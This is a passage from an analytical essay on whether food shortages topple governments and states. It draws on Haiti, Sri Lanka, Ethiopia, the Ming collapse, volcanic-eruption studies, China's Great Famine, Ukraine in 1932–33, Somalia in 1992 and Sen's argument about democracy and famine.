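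The government had worsened the shortage itself. Its anti-corruption inspections at the ports held up containers of donated beans and vegetables for months, and the food rotted. This was a small example of institutional breakdown worsening a food shortage, though the reform that caused it was probably worth attempting. Préval had also responded to the riots by announcing a subsidy to cut the price of a 50-pound sack of rice from 51 dollars to 43, but the senators went ahead anyway.

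Sixteen of the 17 senators present voted against Alexis, as Delva and Loney reported in *Haiti's government falls after food riots*. The other ten senators, from Alexis's own party, stayed away, according to The Age's *Haiti's PM forced out by food price riots* (2008). The opposition could therefore use the riots to take a post it had wanted anyway, and the prime minister's allies chose not to defend him. The Los Angeles Times reported suspicions that supporters of the exiled former president Jean-Bertrand Aristide were stirring up the protests.

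Haitian prime ministers often lose their jobs. *Haitian News Flash* (2009) quotes a count of five in five years. According to Global Voices' *Is the Haitian parliament's revocation of Prime Minister Céant's another feat* (2019), Prime Minister Alexis's successor, Michèle Pierre-Louis, took office only after the post had been vacant for five months, and senators removed her in October 2009, accusing her of responding slowly to the crisis and misusing hurricane relief money. Food prices explain when Alexis fell better than they explain why a Haitian government fell. President Préval stayed in office until his term ended in 2011. Haiti had no army that could desert him, and some 9,000 UN peacekeepers helped keep order.

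### Sri Lanka: a loop that started and stopped

Sri Lanka's crisis began with sharp tax cuts by the new president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, late in 2019. Government revenue fell by roughly a quarter the following year. The pandemic closed the hotels, and foreign lenders stopped lending. The central bank kept repaying foreign debt and propping up the rupee, so its reserves fell from about 7.6 billion dollars at the end of 2019 to under 2 billion in March 2022, little of which it could spend.

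In the spring of 2021 Rajapaksa banned imports of synthetic fertiliser with almost no warning. He presented the ban as a move to organic farming, and it also saved dollars. Farmers protested, and the government lifted most of the ban in November, too late to save the main rice crop. The harvest in early 2022 was more than a third smaller than the previous year's.

Sri Lanka then had to buy rice abroad with dollars that it also needed for fuel and fertiliser. Farmers could legally use fertiliser again when they planted the smaller second crop that spring, but little was available and world prices were very high. That harvest was poor too, partly because replacing the rice lost in the first season had left fewer dollars for fertiliser.

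By the end of March 2022, power cuts in Sri Lanka lasted up to 13 hours a day, and a crowd gathered outside the president's private home. Most of the cabinet resigned within days, and about 40 members of parliament left the ruling coalition, depriving it of its majority. On 12 April the government stopped repaying most of its foreign debt. The prime minister, the president's brother Mahinda, resigned in May after government supporters attacked a protest camp. On 9 July protesters took over the president's official residence after the troops there fired warning shots and then gave way. Four days later President Rajapaksa flew to the Maldives on a military aircraft, and he resigned after reaching Singapore.

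The failed harvest cost Rajapaksa support among farmers, many of whom had voted for him, and made rice expensive for everyone else. But the first crowds in Colombo were angry about electricity and fuel, and the currency crisis would probably have come without the ban. Food inflation also peaked after he fled, rising from about 80 per cent a year in June to about 95 per cent in September.

Conditions then improved. The UN's food agencies estimated that 6.3 million people, more than a quarter of the population, were short of food in mid-2022, and 3.9 million by early 2023. The main harvest that spring recovered much of the loss, and by the autumn of 2023 overall inflation was below 2 per cent.

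Lifting the ban was necessary for this recovery but not enough, since the second harvest failed after the ban ended. Money from abroad helped more. India provided close to 4 billion dollars in credit and deferred payments during 2022, and foreign lenders and donors paid for fertiliser. The default also helped, because dollars that would have gone to creditors could buy fuel. The improvement had already begun by March 2023, when the International Monetary Fund's board approved the loan of about 3 billion dollars that often gets the credit. The prospect of the loan may have helped earlier by giving the government a reason to raise taxes and others a reason to lend.

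The civil service's contribution is the hardest to measure, because no comparison case exists. Officials used the money to get fertiliser to villages before their planting dates, and they rationed petrol with digital codes. The central bank, under a new governor, raised interest rates by seven percentage points in one day in April. Within a week of the president's resignation, parliament elected Ranil Wickremesinghe to succeed him. Sri Lanka lost a president, a prime minister and its credit, but it kept nearly all of the institutions it needed to use outside help. Without a working ministry of agriculture, the third harvest might have been no better than the second, even with the same loans.

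### Deaths and political results

| Episode | Deaths from hunger | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1958 | Tens of thousands | Emperor stayed |
| Ethiopia, 1965–66 | Tens of thousands | Emperor stayed |
| Ethiopia, 1972–75 | 40,000–80,000, perhaps more | Army deposed the emperor |
| Ethiopia, 1983–85 | Several hundred thousand at least | Rulers stayed until 1991 |
| Haiti, 2008 | No famine | Prime minister dismissed, president stayed |
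| Sri Lanka, 2022 | No famine | President fled |

Ethiopia's government survived the deadliest famine in the table. Mengistu Haile Mariam, who led the Derg, stayed in power until rebel armies closed in on the capital six years after the famine. Human Rights Watch's *Evil Days* holds his government directly responsible for the deaths of at least half a million civilians. Two other governments lost leaders over shortages that hardly show up in mortality figures. The six episodes were chosen partly because they are famous, so they cannot show how often food shortages bring down governments. They do make it hard to believe that a ruler's risk of losing power rises steadily with the number of dead.

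The model of protest above suggests one reason. In it, hardship reduces what people give up by protesting, which is right for an unemployed clerk in Colombo. But a family in Wollo with nothing to eat loses time it needs to look for food, and the capital may be a week's walk away. People probably give up less by protesting as they get poorer, then much more as they begin to starve.

Governments seem to know that unrest in cities threatens them. Carter and Bates found that after civil unrest, governments in poor and middle-income countries shifted prices in favour of city consumers. They also found that the link between food price shocks and civil war disappeared once they accounted for such policies. If rulers usually placate the cities in time, hunger topples only those who have run out of money to do so, as Rajapaksa had, or have lost the support of the people meant to protect them. Bread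 shortages in Petrograd in 1917 and high bread prices in Khartoum in 2018 and 2019 brought down rulers only after soldiers or generals had changed sides.

A ruler's fall can also weaken the loop between hunger and institutional breakdown. Rajapaksa's departure brought in a government that foreign lenders were willing to deal with. In Ethiopia, the Wollo famine led officials to set up a powerful relief commission. But the Derg also executed 60 officials of the old regime, and by 1977 it was fighting across the northern provinces against left-wing fronts and against lords who had lost land or office.

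## Can failed harvests destroy a state?

Sri Lanka's ministries survived the fall of its president in 2022. The Ming dynasty, which had ruled China since 1368, lost its capital, its armies and eventually the whole country. In April 1644 a rebel army under Li Zicheng took Beijing, and the Chongzhen emperor hanged himself on a hill behind the palace. Six weeks later the Manchus, who had been fighting the Ming from the north-east, took the city from the rebels and made it the capital of their own Qing dynasty. Remnants of the Ming court held out in the south until 1662. Much of the country had suffered drought and famine for years before Beijing fell, and the records are detailed enough to trace how hunger and the state affected each other.

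### From drought to rebellion

The trouble began on the northern frontier, almost a century earlier. Soldiers there lived mainly on grain from military farms. As the north became colder and drier, sand spread over the fields and the farm system failed, so the government had to pay for the troops' food. Military spending rose from 64 per cent of the budget in 1548–1569 to 76 per cent in 1570–1589. The share left for everything else, including famine relief, fell by a third, from 36 to 24 per cent. The weather was probably not the only reason for the rise in military spending. *The spatio-temporal evolution of the Chongzhen drought (1627–1644) in China* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) notes that wars with the Mongols also became much more frequent in the sixteenth century.

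Over the dynasty's last decades, grain production per head fell by 20 to 50 per cent in most parts of China. A drought then lasted from 1627 to 1644, possibly the worst in eastern China for 1,500 years. Chen and colleagues mapped it from 1,802 reports of drought and 1,977 reports of famine, most of them from local chronicles. They graded droughts only by natural signs, such as dry wells or a summer without rain, and graded famines on a scale from food shortage to mass death and cannibalism. The drought hit the north-west first, above all Shaanxi province, and moved to the northern plain after 1633. Between 1638 and 1641 it spread across the whole north and into the Yangtze basin. Famine peaked in the same years as the drought, in 1640 in the north and north-west and in 1641 around the lower Yangtze.

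The density of drought reports explained 67 per cent of the variation in the density of famine reports. Chen and colleagues treat this figure as drought's share in causing the famine, but it doesn't establish that, because both kinds of report come from the same chronicles. A county with a diligent chronicler will tend to have more of both, and a county at war may have few of either.

The army that took Beijing came from the devastated north-west. The rebels were nearly destroyed in 1633 and again in 1638, and both times they recovered by recruiting famine victims. Drought also disrupted government troops' food supply. The studies of crop prices could not test a case like this, in which the harvest had failed and farmers with nothing to reap gave up very little by joining an army.

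### What the war did to food

The Ming government paid for its wars with three extra taxes, introduced in 1618 to fight the Manchus, in 1637 to put down the peasant rebels and in 1639 to train new armies. By 1639 the three together came to more than the regular tax revenue of a normal year. The second tax shows most clearly how hunger and state breakdown reinforced each other. Drought caused hunger, hunger drove people to join the rebels, and the government paid to fight them by raising taxes on farmers in the middle of the drought.

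An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A family harvests ten sacks of grain, pays one in tax and needs five to live. Drought cuts the harvest to six sacks, and the extra levies raise the tax to two. The levies therefore add a quarter to the four sacks lost to drought. That is far from a runaway loop, but it leaves the family with four sacks, when without the extra tax it would have had the five it needed.

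War also took money from famine relief, which until then had worked well in some places. Around the lower Yangtze and the Huai river, severe droughts in 1629, 1632 and 1636 were not followed by peaks in famine. Chen and colleagues count 16 kinds of response there, including free porridge, sales of grain below the market price, tax exemptions and shelters for abandoned children. In 1640 and 1641, however, 110 counties in the region reported drought, and relief fell far short of the need. The Grand Canal, the main route for carrying southern grain to Beijing, dried up completely in part of Shandong.

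Kang (2026) argues in *The Little Ice Age, Agricultural Disasters, and Social Resilience Dynamic* that the court made this failure worse when it tried to protect itself against bad harvests. It transferred local funds and relied on silver, which left local communities less able to cope by themselves. Moving resources between regions helps only while some region has a surplus. Harvests in the north and south began to fail together from the mid-sixteenth century, and by the early seventeenth century this had led to repeated relief failures and rebellion. The source is a conference abstract without figures, but its argument fits what happened around the lower Yangtze, where relief held as long as droughts lasted only a single year.

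Hunger also destroyed the means of growing food. In 1641 a chronicler in Neihuang county, Henan, wrote that "there was land, but no people and cattle". In nearby Xinzheng, famine and then plague killed seven people in ten, and the wheat ripened with nobody to harvest it.

Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of how strong this second half of the loop was. If war and misgovernment had replaced drought as the main cause of hunger, famine should have stayed high after the rains returned, because the fighting was still getting worse. More wars took place in China in 1645 than in any other year between 850 and 1911. Yet famine reports declined from 1642 along with the drought, though more slowly. Drought in one year correlated with famine in the same year (0.71) and the next year (0.58), but the correlation with famine two years later was 0.27 and not statistically significant. The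 loop therefore seems to have prolonged the famine by a year or so without replacing drought as its main cause. The test is limited because the series stops in 1644 and fewer records survive from the places with the most fighting. Deaths would also have reduced hunger, even if farming had not recovered, because fewer people needed food.

Famine seems to have helped rebels overthrow the Ming state, whose finances had been deteriorating for decades. The dynasty had survived a comparably severe drought in 1585–1590, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Collapse of Ming Dynasty Actually Began with Wanli Megadrought, Tree-ring Research Shows* (2024). That earlier drought may have weakened the dynasty, but it came before all three of the extra taxes.

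### The eruption at the turn of 1641

Mount Parker, a volcano in the southern Philippines, erupted at the turn of the year 1640–41. A large eruption throws sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms a haze that reflects sunlight, cools the ground and can weaken the monsoon that brings China its summer rain. Huang's *Did volcanic eruptions ruin China's Ming dynasty and undermine the Qing?* suggests adding the eruption to the usual explanations for the fall of the Ming, such as court factions, the power of the eunuchs and the Manchus.

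The drought began before the Parker eruption could have had any effect. Stoffel, Corona and colleagues (2022), in *Climatic, weather, and socio-economic conditions corresponding to the mid-17th-century eruption cluster*, count 91 Chinese counties reporting drought in 1638, 109 in 1639 and 303 in 1640, perhaps the driest year in the region since at least 1470. *One Drought and One Volcanic Eruption Influenced the History of China*, a study based on climate reconstructions and simulations, suggests that the eruption intensified and lengthened a natural drought that was already under way. That could help explain why 1641 was so bad in the lower Yangtze, where earlier droughts had ended after a year.

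Huang's article is based on Warren (2026), *Connecting volcanic climate impacts to famine in China using the REACHES database*, which makes a more cautious claim than the headline. Warren compared famine reports in the five years before and after each of 13 major eruptions between 1440 and 1900. Famine was more common than usual in the north in the year of an eruption, in the south a year later, and in central China over the next three years, with a strong peak in the third. With 33 comparisons for famine alone (three regions and 11 years), one or two should look significant by chance. Most of the worst famine years were not close to an eruption. Warren concludes that eruptions raise the risk of famine in China but are not its main cause, and that state relief could sometimes delay or counteract their effects.

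### Sixty-eight dynasties and 156 eruptions

One dynasty is not enough to tell whether shocks of this kind regularly bring states down, so Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) examined two thousand years of Chinese history in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes of Chinese dynastic collapse*. They compiled the end dates of 68 dynasties from 56 reference works and dated 156 eruptions from sulphate layers in polar ice. For 62 of the 68 collapses, at least one eruption occurred in the 13-year window from ten years before the collapse to two years after it, with the last two years included to allow for dating errors.

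This sounds overwhelming until one asks how often it would happen by chance. If 156 eruptions occur at random over about 1,915 years, then

156 / 1,915 ≈ 0.081 eruptions a year

13 × 0.081 ≈ 1.06 eruptions expected in a window

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−1.06) ≈ 0.65

and 0.65 × 68 gives about 44 collapses with an eruption close by, even if volcanoes had no effect on dynasties. The finding is therefore an excess of about 18. Gao and colleagues knew that chance would produce many matches. They had a computer scatter the 68 collapse dates at random 10,000 times and counted the eruptions in the windows each time. Only about five in 10,000 arrangements had as many as the real dates did (p = 0.0005).

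That figure is probably too small, because dynastic collapses were clustered in time. When China was divided, as in the fourth and fifth centuries and again in the tenth, many short-lived kingdoms fell within a few decades of each other. Min fell in 945 and Later Jin in 946, so one eruption shortly before could count for both. Randomizing each date separately breaks up these clusters and makes large numbers of chance matches look rarer than they are. If all 68 collapses were independent, 62 matches would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 44. With the same proportion of matches, the gap would be about 3.2 standard deviations for 34 independent events and 2.2 for 17, which is only just significant. A fairer test would shift the whole list of collapses along the timeline, keeping the gaps between them.

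Other checks by Gao and colleagues support the study's finding. They tested windows of many lengths, and although 0.0005 was the best result, the shorter windows were all significant at the 95 per cent level. Eruptions were not unusually common between 11 and 25 years before a collapse. The pattern also held separately before and after 850, but each period contains one of the eras of division, so this does not remove the problem of clusters.

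The list of collapses also includes brief usurpations, such as Wang Mang's Xin dynasty of 9–23 CE, and changes of ruling family that left much of the bureaucracy in place, so many entries are closer to the fall of a government than to the collapse of a state. Forty-four of the 68 dynasties also have at least one alternative end date. If the Ming ended in 1662, as some historians hold, the Parker eruption came too early to count.

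### Small eruptions, large eruptions and war

Gao and colleagues also asked whether an eruption did more damage to a dynasty already in trouble, which they measured by the number of wars recorded each year from 850 to 1911. Twenty-five of the collapses happened in that period. Dynasties that fell after small eruptions had usually seen a lot of war in the years before, while those that fell after large eruptions had usually seen less. Across the 25 cases, the correlation between eruption size and the amount of earlier war was −0.41.

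One interpretation is that a small eruption can bring down a dynasty that war has already weakened, while a large one can do so without much war beforehand. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 after more war than any other in the sample and no eruption, and Western Liao, Min and Later Jin fell after large eruptions and little war. The Ming does not fit the pattern, since it fell after both a large eruption and a great deal of war.

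The reasoning is sound, and an invented example shows why the correlation should be negative. Suppose a dynasty falls when its points for war and for eruptions add up to ten. A dynasty with nine points for war needs only one for eruptions, while a dynasty with two needs eight. Among dynasties that fell, more war will therefore go with smaller eruptions, even if the two are unrelated in ordinary years. Gao and colleagues found almost no correlation in ordinary years (−0.07), which supports their reading. However, they had only 25 cases, the −0.41 correlation was the strongest result from a range of time spans, and two of the cases at the volcanic extreme, Min and Later Jin, are nearly the same event.

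The absence of a collapse after some of the largest eruptions is harder to explain. The sulphur figures below come from Stoffel and colleagues.

| Eruption | Sulphur reaching the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Dynasty that fell soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Samalas, 1257 | 59.4 | None |
| Huaynaputina, 1600 | 18.9 | None |
| Parker, probably with Komaga-take in Japan, 1640–41 | 18.7 | Ming, 1644 |
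| Tambora, 1815 | 28.1 | None |

Gao and colleagues acknowledge these cases and add another, an immense eruption in 626. Samalas and Tambora did not bring down a dynasty, and Europe's governments also survived Tambora, so a large eruption does not seem to be enough by itself. The Ming faced two eruptions of almost the same size 40 years apart (second and third rows). It survived the first, when it had not yet imposed the extra taxes and was not fighting a peasant war, and fell soon after the second. The effects on China's weather may have differed, since a severe drought was already under way in 1640. Even so, the comparison suggests that the state's condition mattered more than the size of the eruption.

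Eruptions are attractive evidence because no dynasty can cause one. They share this advantage with the instrumental variables in the price studies, but they also share a weakness, because an eruption may affect a dynasty in ways unrelated to food. Many Chinese believed that rulers governed by a mandate of heaven, which they could lose if they failed their people. Volcanic haze dims the sun and darkens lunar eclipses, and a rebel could point to either as a sign that the ruler had lost the mandate. The cold that follows an eruption can also ruin pasture beyond the frontier and push herding peoples to invade.

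Warren's results add to the doubt that eruptions cause collapses through food shortages. Gao and colleagues' numbers imply roughly five collapses per hundred years near an eruption and fewer than one per hundred years at other times. Warren found at best a very weak correlation between volcanic haze and famine, and only in central China. If eruptions barely affect famine, it is hard to see how famine could be the main reason they multiply the risk of collapse fivefold. The two studies cover different periods and Warren's has only 13 eruptions, so their results may be compatible, but omens and the clustering of collapses could each explain part of the higher rate near eruptions.

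Belief in the mandate may also have helped to end the disorder. On average, war dropped quickly from about the third year after a collapse, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the belief made it easier to accept whoever won. If so, custom provided a way to end the cycle of hunger and breakdown, though only after terrible suffering.

### Europe's cold century

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis*, examined how 14 measures of farming, the economy and population in Europe responded to temperature from 1500 to 1800. By their account, when Europe cooled between 1560 and 1660, farming suffered first, then the economy and society, and then population, ending in what historians call the General Crisis of the seventeenth century, a run of wars, revolts and famines across the continent. A summary from Zhang's university, the University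 of Hong Kong's *How Climate Change Sparks Major Human Crises*, describes climate change as the ultimate cause and the economic downturn that followed it as the direct one.

The usual statistical tool for such claims is the Granger test, which asks whether the past of one thing helps to predict another. In its simplest form, the test fits the equation

war(t) = a + b × war(t−1) + c × cold(t−1)

If *c* is reliably different from zero, last year's cold improves the forecast of this year's war beyond what last year's war already provides. The test cannot rule out a third factor that caused both, and this analysis left out rainfall and the motives of rulers. Europe also had only one great cold phase in these three centuries, so the 14 measures that worsened in turn during it describe a single crisis and cannot show that the sequence would repeat.

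In a follow-up study, *Climate Change and Macro-Economic Cycles in Pre-Industrial Europe*, the same group (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) separated slow trends from short fluctuations. They found that climate significantly affected the economy only in the slow trends, with no detectable effect from single bad years. This result fits the long decline of the Ming frontier farms better than the idea that one terrible harvest can destroy a state.

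### What historians object to

Historians have long distrusted attempts to explain politics by climate. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present* (White, Collet and colleagues, 2025), a review by historians and social scientists, describes several problems with the large statistical studies. Lists of early wars are unreliable, some of the climate measures have no clear bearing on conflict, and the methods can mistake slow trends for connections between the two. The studies also tend to imply that bad weather was enough to cause a war, when a closer look would show that it affected only the war's timing.

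*Interrogating the Links between Climate Change, Food Crises and Social Stability* (2022) argues that drought often does not lead to famine, that politics frequently matters more than rainfall when it does, and that even very large famines need not bring down a state. Starving people are usually too weak to rebel. The Ming is a partial exception, because the rebel armies took in famine victims by offering them a way to eat.

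White and colleagues accept much of the criticism of the statistics but reply that detailed case studies are also biased, since historians choose exceptional periods and rarely consider cases in which the climate might have been favourable. They also defend the narrower claim that climate can be a necessary part of a set of causes that are sufficient only together. Their example is Anatolia in the 1590s, where Ottoman army requisitions set off a large rebellion because drought, cold and famine had already struck the region. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the weather or the requisitions caused the revolt.

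The Ming evidence supports the narrower claim that failed harvests can help destroy a state. Without the drought, the rebels might not have recovered in 1633 or 1638, and without the Manchu war, the government would have had more money for relief and for fighting them. We can't know how the 1640s would have gone without one or the other, but the dynasty survived the harvest failures of 1590 and 1600, so harvest failure alone is unlikely to have been enough.

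Stoffel and colleagues describe the Catholic rebellion that broke out in Ireland in October 1641. Some 8,000 witness statements, mostly from Protestants, contain many accounts of a bitterly cold winter, but that winter came after the rising began, so it cannot have started it. Poor harvests from 1639 to 1641 may have contributed. Bad harvests in earlier decades also had a slower effect, through debt. They had driven landowners to borrow, those who defaulted often lost their land, and some of the rebels set about destroying loan agreements. A study that looked only at the weather and politics of 1641 would miss most of these links.

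In Finland, then under Swedish rule, frost in September 1641 cut the western harvest to half its normal level. Sweden was conscripting peasants for the Thirty Years' War, and nearly half the farms had lost a man to the army. Severe hunger followed, and in many districts officials listed a fifth or a quarter of the farms as deserted. Estonia also had cold, wet summers, but its shortages probably never became an acute crisis. It escaped this conscription, but it also lies further south and suffered less from the frost. The army's demands made hunger worse in Finland much as they did in China, but Sweden had no rebel army at home for the hungry to join, and the state survived.

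Earlier Granger tests on Europe and China, which White and colleagues review, found that the link between cold and war weakened as states became more capable and farmers grew a wider range of crops. Witch trials in early modern Europe followed the same pattern. Cold summers coincided with waves of prosecutions in central Europe, where hungry villagers blamed magic for hailstorms and lost crops, and weak governments gave in to them. Such accusations had little success in France and the Dutch Republic, which had more developed administrations.

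## How does failing government cause famine?

In the 1630s and 1640s the Ming government harmed hungry people in two ways. Its tax collectors took grain from families who no longer had enough, and it lost the power to protect and relieve people across much of the north. Twentieth-century governments did both on a larger scale, often separately. A strong government can take food from people or keep it from reaching them. A government that has lost its capacity cannot stop armed men from emptying granaries, closing roads or robbing relief convoys. Only the second kind of failure is institutional breakdown, so how strongly food shocks and breakdown reinforce each other depends partly on how much hunger each kind has caused.

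### A quota fixed before the harvest

China's Great Famine killed 16.5 to 45 million people from 1959 to 1961, more than any other famine on record. The country was at peace, and the Communist government controlled the villages closely enough to ban private stores of grain and stop peasants from leaving. Each autumn it collected grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imported industrial equipment. In 1958 it launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming that took workers and land away from grain. The 1959 harvest was about 15 per cent smaller per head than the 1958 harvest.

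The fall in China's 1959 harvest need not have starved anyone. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimated that the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day after the state took its share. They estimated that people needed about 1,870 for heavy farm work and healthy child growth, and about 800 for bare survival. The survival figure looks too low for people working through a winter, but the average supply was well above the higher figure too. Millions could have died only if the food was very unevenly distributed. Death rates did vary widely between provinces. Surprisingly, they were higher in provinces that grew more food per head, but only during the famine.

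Meng and her colleagues trace this to the grain quotas. Officials estimated what each area should produce, subtracted what its people needed for food and seed, and took the rest. Checking a harvest could take more than a year, so they based their estimates on output from two or more years earlier. When a harvest failed, the quota stayed roughly the same.

In this invented example, two villages each need 60 tonnes of grain a year to keep everyone alive, and officials set quotas that leave each village 100 tonnes in a normal year.

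| Tonnes of grain | Hill village | Valley village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 120 | 240 |
| Quota, set in advance | 20 | 140 |
| Left in a normal year | 100 | 100 |
| Harvest after a 20 per cent fall | 96 | 192 |
| Left after the quota | 76 | 52 |

The valley village starves even though it grows twice as much as the hill village. Together the villages still have 128 tonnes of grain, more than the 120 they need, but nobody is allowed to move grain or people between them. Everyone could have lived if the state had cut the valley's quota by 8 tonnes, which was 5 per cent of all the grain it collected.

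China's leaders had several reasons for not adjusting the quotas. A committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions, and news travelled slowly because decades of war had wrecked the roads and railways. A political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. Local officials sometimes understated harvests to keep grain back and sometimes overstated them to win promotion, and a fixed quota gave them less to gain by lying. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the leadership that famine was possible, but it kept collecting grain. The Chinese state could therefore take grain effectively but was poor at measuring how much there was, and gathering that information is also part of state capacity.

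To estimate how many deaths the rigid quotas caused, Meng and colleagues compared each province's expected and actual harvests. They found that death rates rose when the harvest fell short of expectations, and they attribute between 32 and 43 per cent of the famine deaths to the quotas. The lower figure accounts for how zealously each province carried out the Great Leap. Other causes may explain the remaining deaths, and an earlier study that they cite attributes about 16 per cent of the famine deaths to the radicalism of provincial leaders.

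The pattern behind the estimate is better supported than the percentage. It also appears within provinces, where counties with better land and weather for grain had fewer survivors in 1990 from the generation born around the famine. The productive provinces had not been more zealous about the Great Leap, which rules out zeal as the explanation. But the percentage rests on only 19 provinces, and on expected harvests that the researchers reconstructed from earlier output because they did not have the actual targets.

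Hunger then cut the next harvest. By 1960 farm workers were weak, and villagers had eaten much of the seed and some of the unripe crop. Hunger can reduce food production in this way, causing more hunger, even without institutional breakdown. The government ended this cycle in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, drawing down 30 million tonnes of reserves and importing more than it exported.

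### Ukraine in 1932

The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 killed about seven million people, some 40 per cent of them in Ukraine. It came after the government had forced most peasants in Ukraine onto collective farms, and here too officials took grain that people needed to live.

Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. Moscow reduced the amount it took from 7.7 million tonnes to 4.2 million, but its share of the crop still rose from a third to almost half. That left rural people with about half a kilogram of grain each per day, against an estimated need of 0.78. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) calculate in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that rural people would have had 1.01 kilograms if the state had taken nothing. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in the republic could have had 0.79, which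 is just enough. The rest of the Soviet Union had grown enough to do without Ukrainian grain.

Markevich and colleagues found that, among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per head, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians before the famine had more deaths in 1933. The size of the harvest made no clear difference. The link between Ukrainian share and deaths also held among districts within a province, and in Russia as well as Ukraine. Other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians. The researchers estimate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower across Ukraine, Russia and Belarus.

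About half of this difference arose because the state took a larger share of the harvest from provinces with more Ukrainians. Some of the rest may be because the state closed Ukraine's borders in January 1933, trapping starving peasants. Death rates were sharply lower just across the border in Russia.

The 92 per cent figure is inferred, because nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity. Heavily Ukrainian districts might have differed from their neighbours in some other way that made famine worse. The comparisons within provinces make this less likely, and it would be an odd coincidence if the same difference also existed in heavily Ukrainian districts in Russia. In the best-known earlier study, Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft attributed the famine to bad weather and Ukraine's importance as a farming region, and found no bias against Ukrainians as such. Their explanation is hard to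 reconcile with the finding that the harvest did not predict deaths.

Whether Stalin meant to cause a famine is harder to settle, because historians have found no order to do so. The 1928 plan already left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas with the same production target, but it assumed harvests so large that nobody would have starved. The leadership may therefore have intended to punish Ukrainians with a smaller surplus, and decided only in 1932 to keep collecting grain while they died. Markevich and colleagues hold the regime culpable in either case, which seems right. Their evidence for discrimination is much better than their evidence about when the leadership made the decision.

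### Somalia without a state

Somalia's government largely collapsed in 1991. President Mohamed Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January as rebels took the city. The army broke up along clan lines, the ministries stopped working, and the rebel movement split into two factions that shelled each other across the capital from November until March 1992.

Hunger was worst in Somalia's main farming region, between the Jubba and Shabelle rivers in the south. Barre's retreating troops and the militias chasing them crossed it repeatedly until the spring of 1992. They dug up farmers' underground sorghum stores, drove off the animals and carried away seed and tools. Many of the farmers belonged to the Rahanweyn clans or to Bantu communities along the rivers, who had few weapons and little influence over either side. The farmers still had a legal right to their grain, but no police force or court remained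 to enforce it.

*Mortality rates in displaced and resident populations of central Somalia* reports surveys from November and December 1992. In the camps at Baidoa, in the sorghum belt, displaced people had died at a rate of 16.8 per 10,000 a day over the previous 232 days. That is more than eight times the IPC's famine threshold, and at that rate about a third of the people in the camps would die in under eight months. An estimated 74 per cent of the children under five had died. In Afgoi, a river town near Mogadishu, the rate for displaced people and residents together was 4.7. Baidoa's rate does not represent the whole region, because the camps had drawn the most desperate people. The rate may be too low for the camps themselves, because the surveys missed families in which everyone had died.

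Estimates of the death toll are similar. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* gives 220,000 deaths over 12 months. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), a table of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people, gives 240,000 and lists only war and its methods as causes. There was also a drought, and it is hard to say how many people would have died from that alone.

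During Somalia's 1992 famine, relief agencies had no government to guard roads or ports. According to the encyclopedia article *1992 famine in Somalia*, the Red Cross handled three-quarters of the food aid and ran some 400 kitchens, which at their peak helped more than two million people. Cooked food spoils quickly and is hard to resell, so people had less reason to steal it than sacks of rice. Thieves took an average of about 20 per cent of the aid on the routes to the famine areas, often by registering kitchens or villages that did not exist. The Refugee Policy Group, a Washington organisation, estimated that foreign aid saved about 100,000 lives, only about 10,000 of them after American and other troops landed in December 1992. Deaths had largely passed their peak by the time most of the world's press noticed the famine.

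The collapse of the Somali state made this famine possible, but it did not make famine permanent. Somalia had no effective central government for most of the next two decades, yet the World Peace Foundation's table lists no other Somali famine until 2011, when drought and an economic crisis came on top of war. The important factor in 1991 seems to have been that armed men moved back and forth through the farmland while nobody protected the people who worked it. Somalia also shows that taking food doesn't require a strong state, since anyone with enough guns can do it when the state collapses.

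### Elections and newspapers

Sen (1999) argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a substantial famine. Newspapers and opposition parties tell the government and the public that people are starving, and rulers who do nothing risk losing the next election. Prevention is fairly cheap, because famine usually threatens the poorest people, and a public works programme can pay them enough to buy food.

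Sen mainly compares India and China. India had famines until shortly before independence in 1947 and none of that size afterwards, although it remained very poor. In China, the policies behind the Great Famine went uncorrected for three years, with no free press or opposition party to attack them. Sen adds that India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, fed their people through severe droughts.

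Critics most often cite the Indian state of Bihar, where the harvest failed in 1966, as a counterexample. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) cites registered deaths that imply an excess of 1 per 1,000 people in 1966 and 3.5 per 1,000 in 1967, or roughly 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in a state of about 50 million. The records are poor, and demographers who examined them thought they could neither establish nor rule out a large death toll.

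The government's response is better documented, and it was not what we would expect from Sen's theory. Bihar's state government refused to declare a famine before the 1967 elections, and only after it lost did its successor declare one. The central government was at first reluctant to help a state leadership it considered incompetent, although the same party ran both. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain, half of what it had asked for, mostly from the United States.

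Other counterexamples to Sen's claim are weaker. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had famines under relatively free governments, but the World Peace Foundation's table puts the deaths at 3,000 and 40,000. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) reported that people in Rajasthan and Orissa were eating bark and grass while the Indian government held more than 50 million tonnes of surplus grain. Thousands may have died. This case does not refute Sen's claim, because the claim concerns sudden mass deprivation and he has never said that democracy ends chronic hunger. It does suggest that the political pressure he describes works much better on a dramatic emergency than on a slow one.

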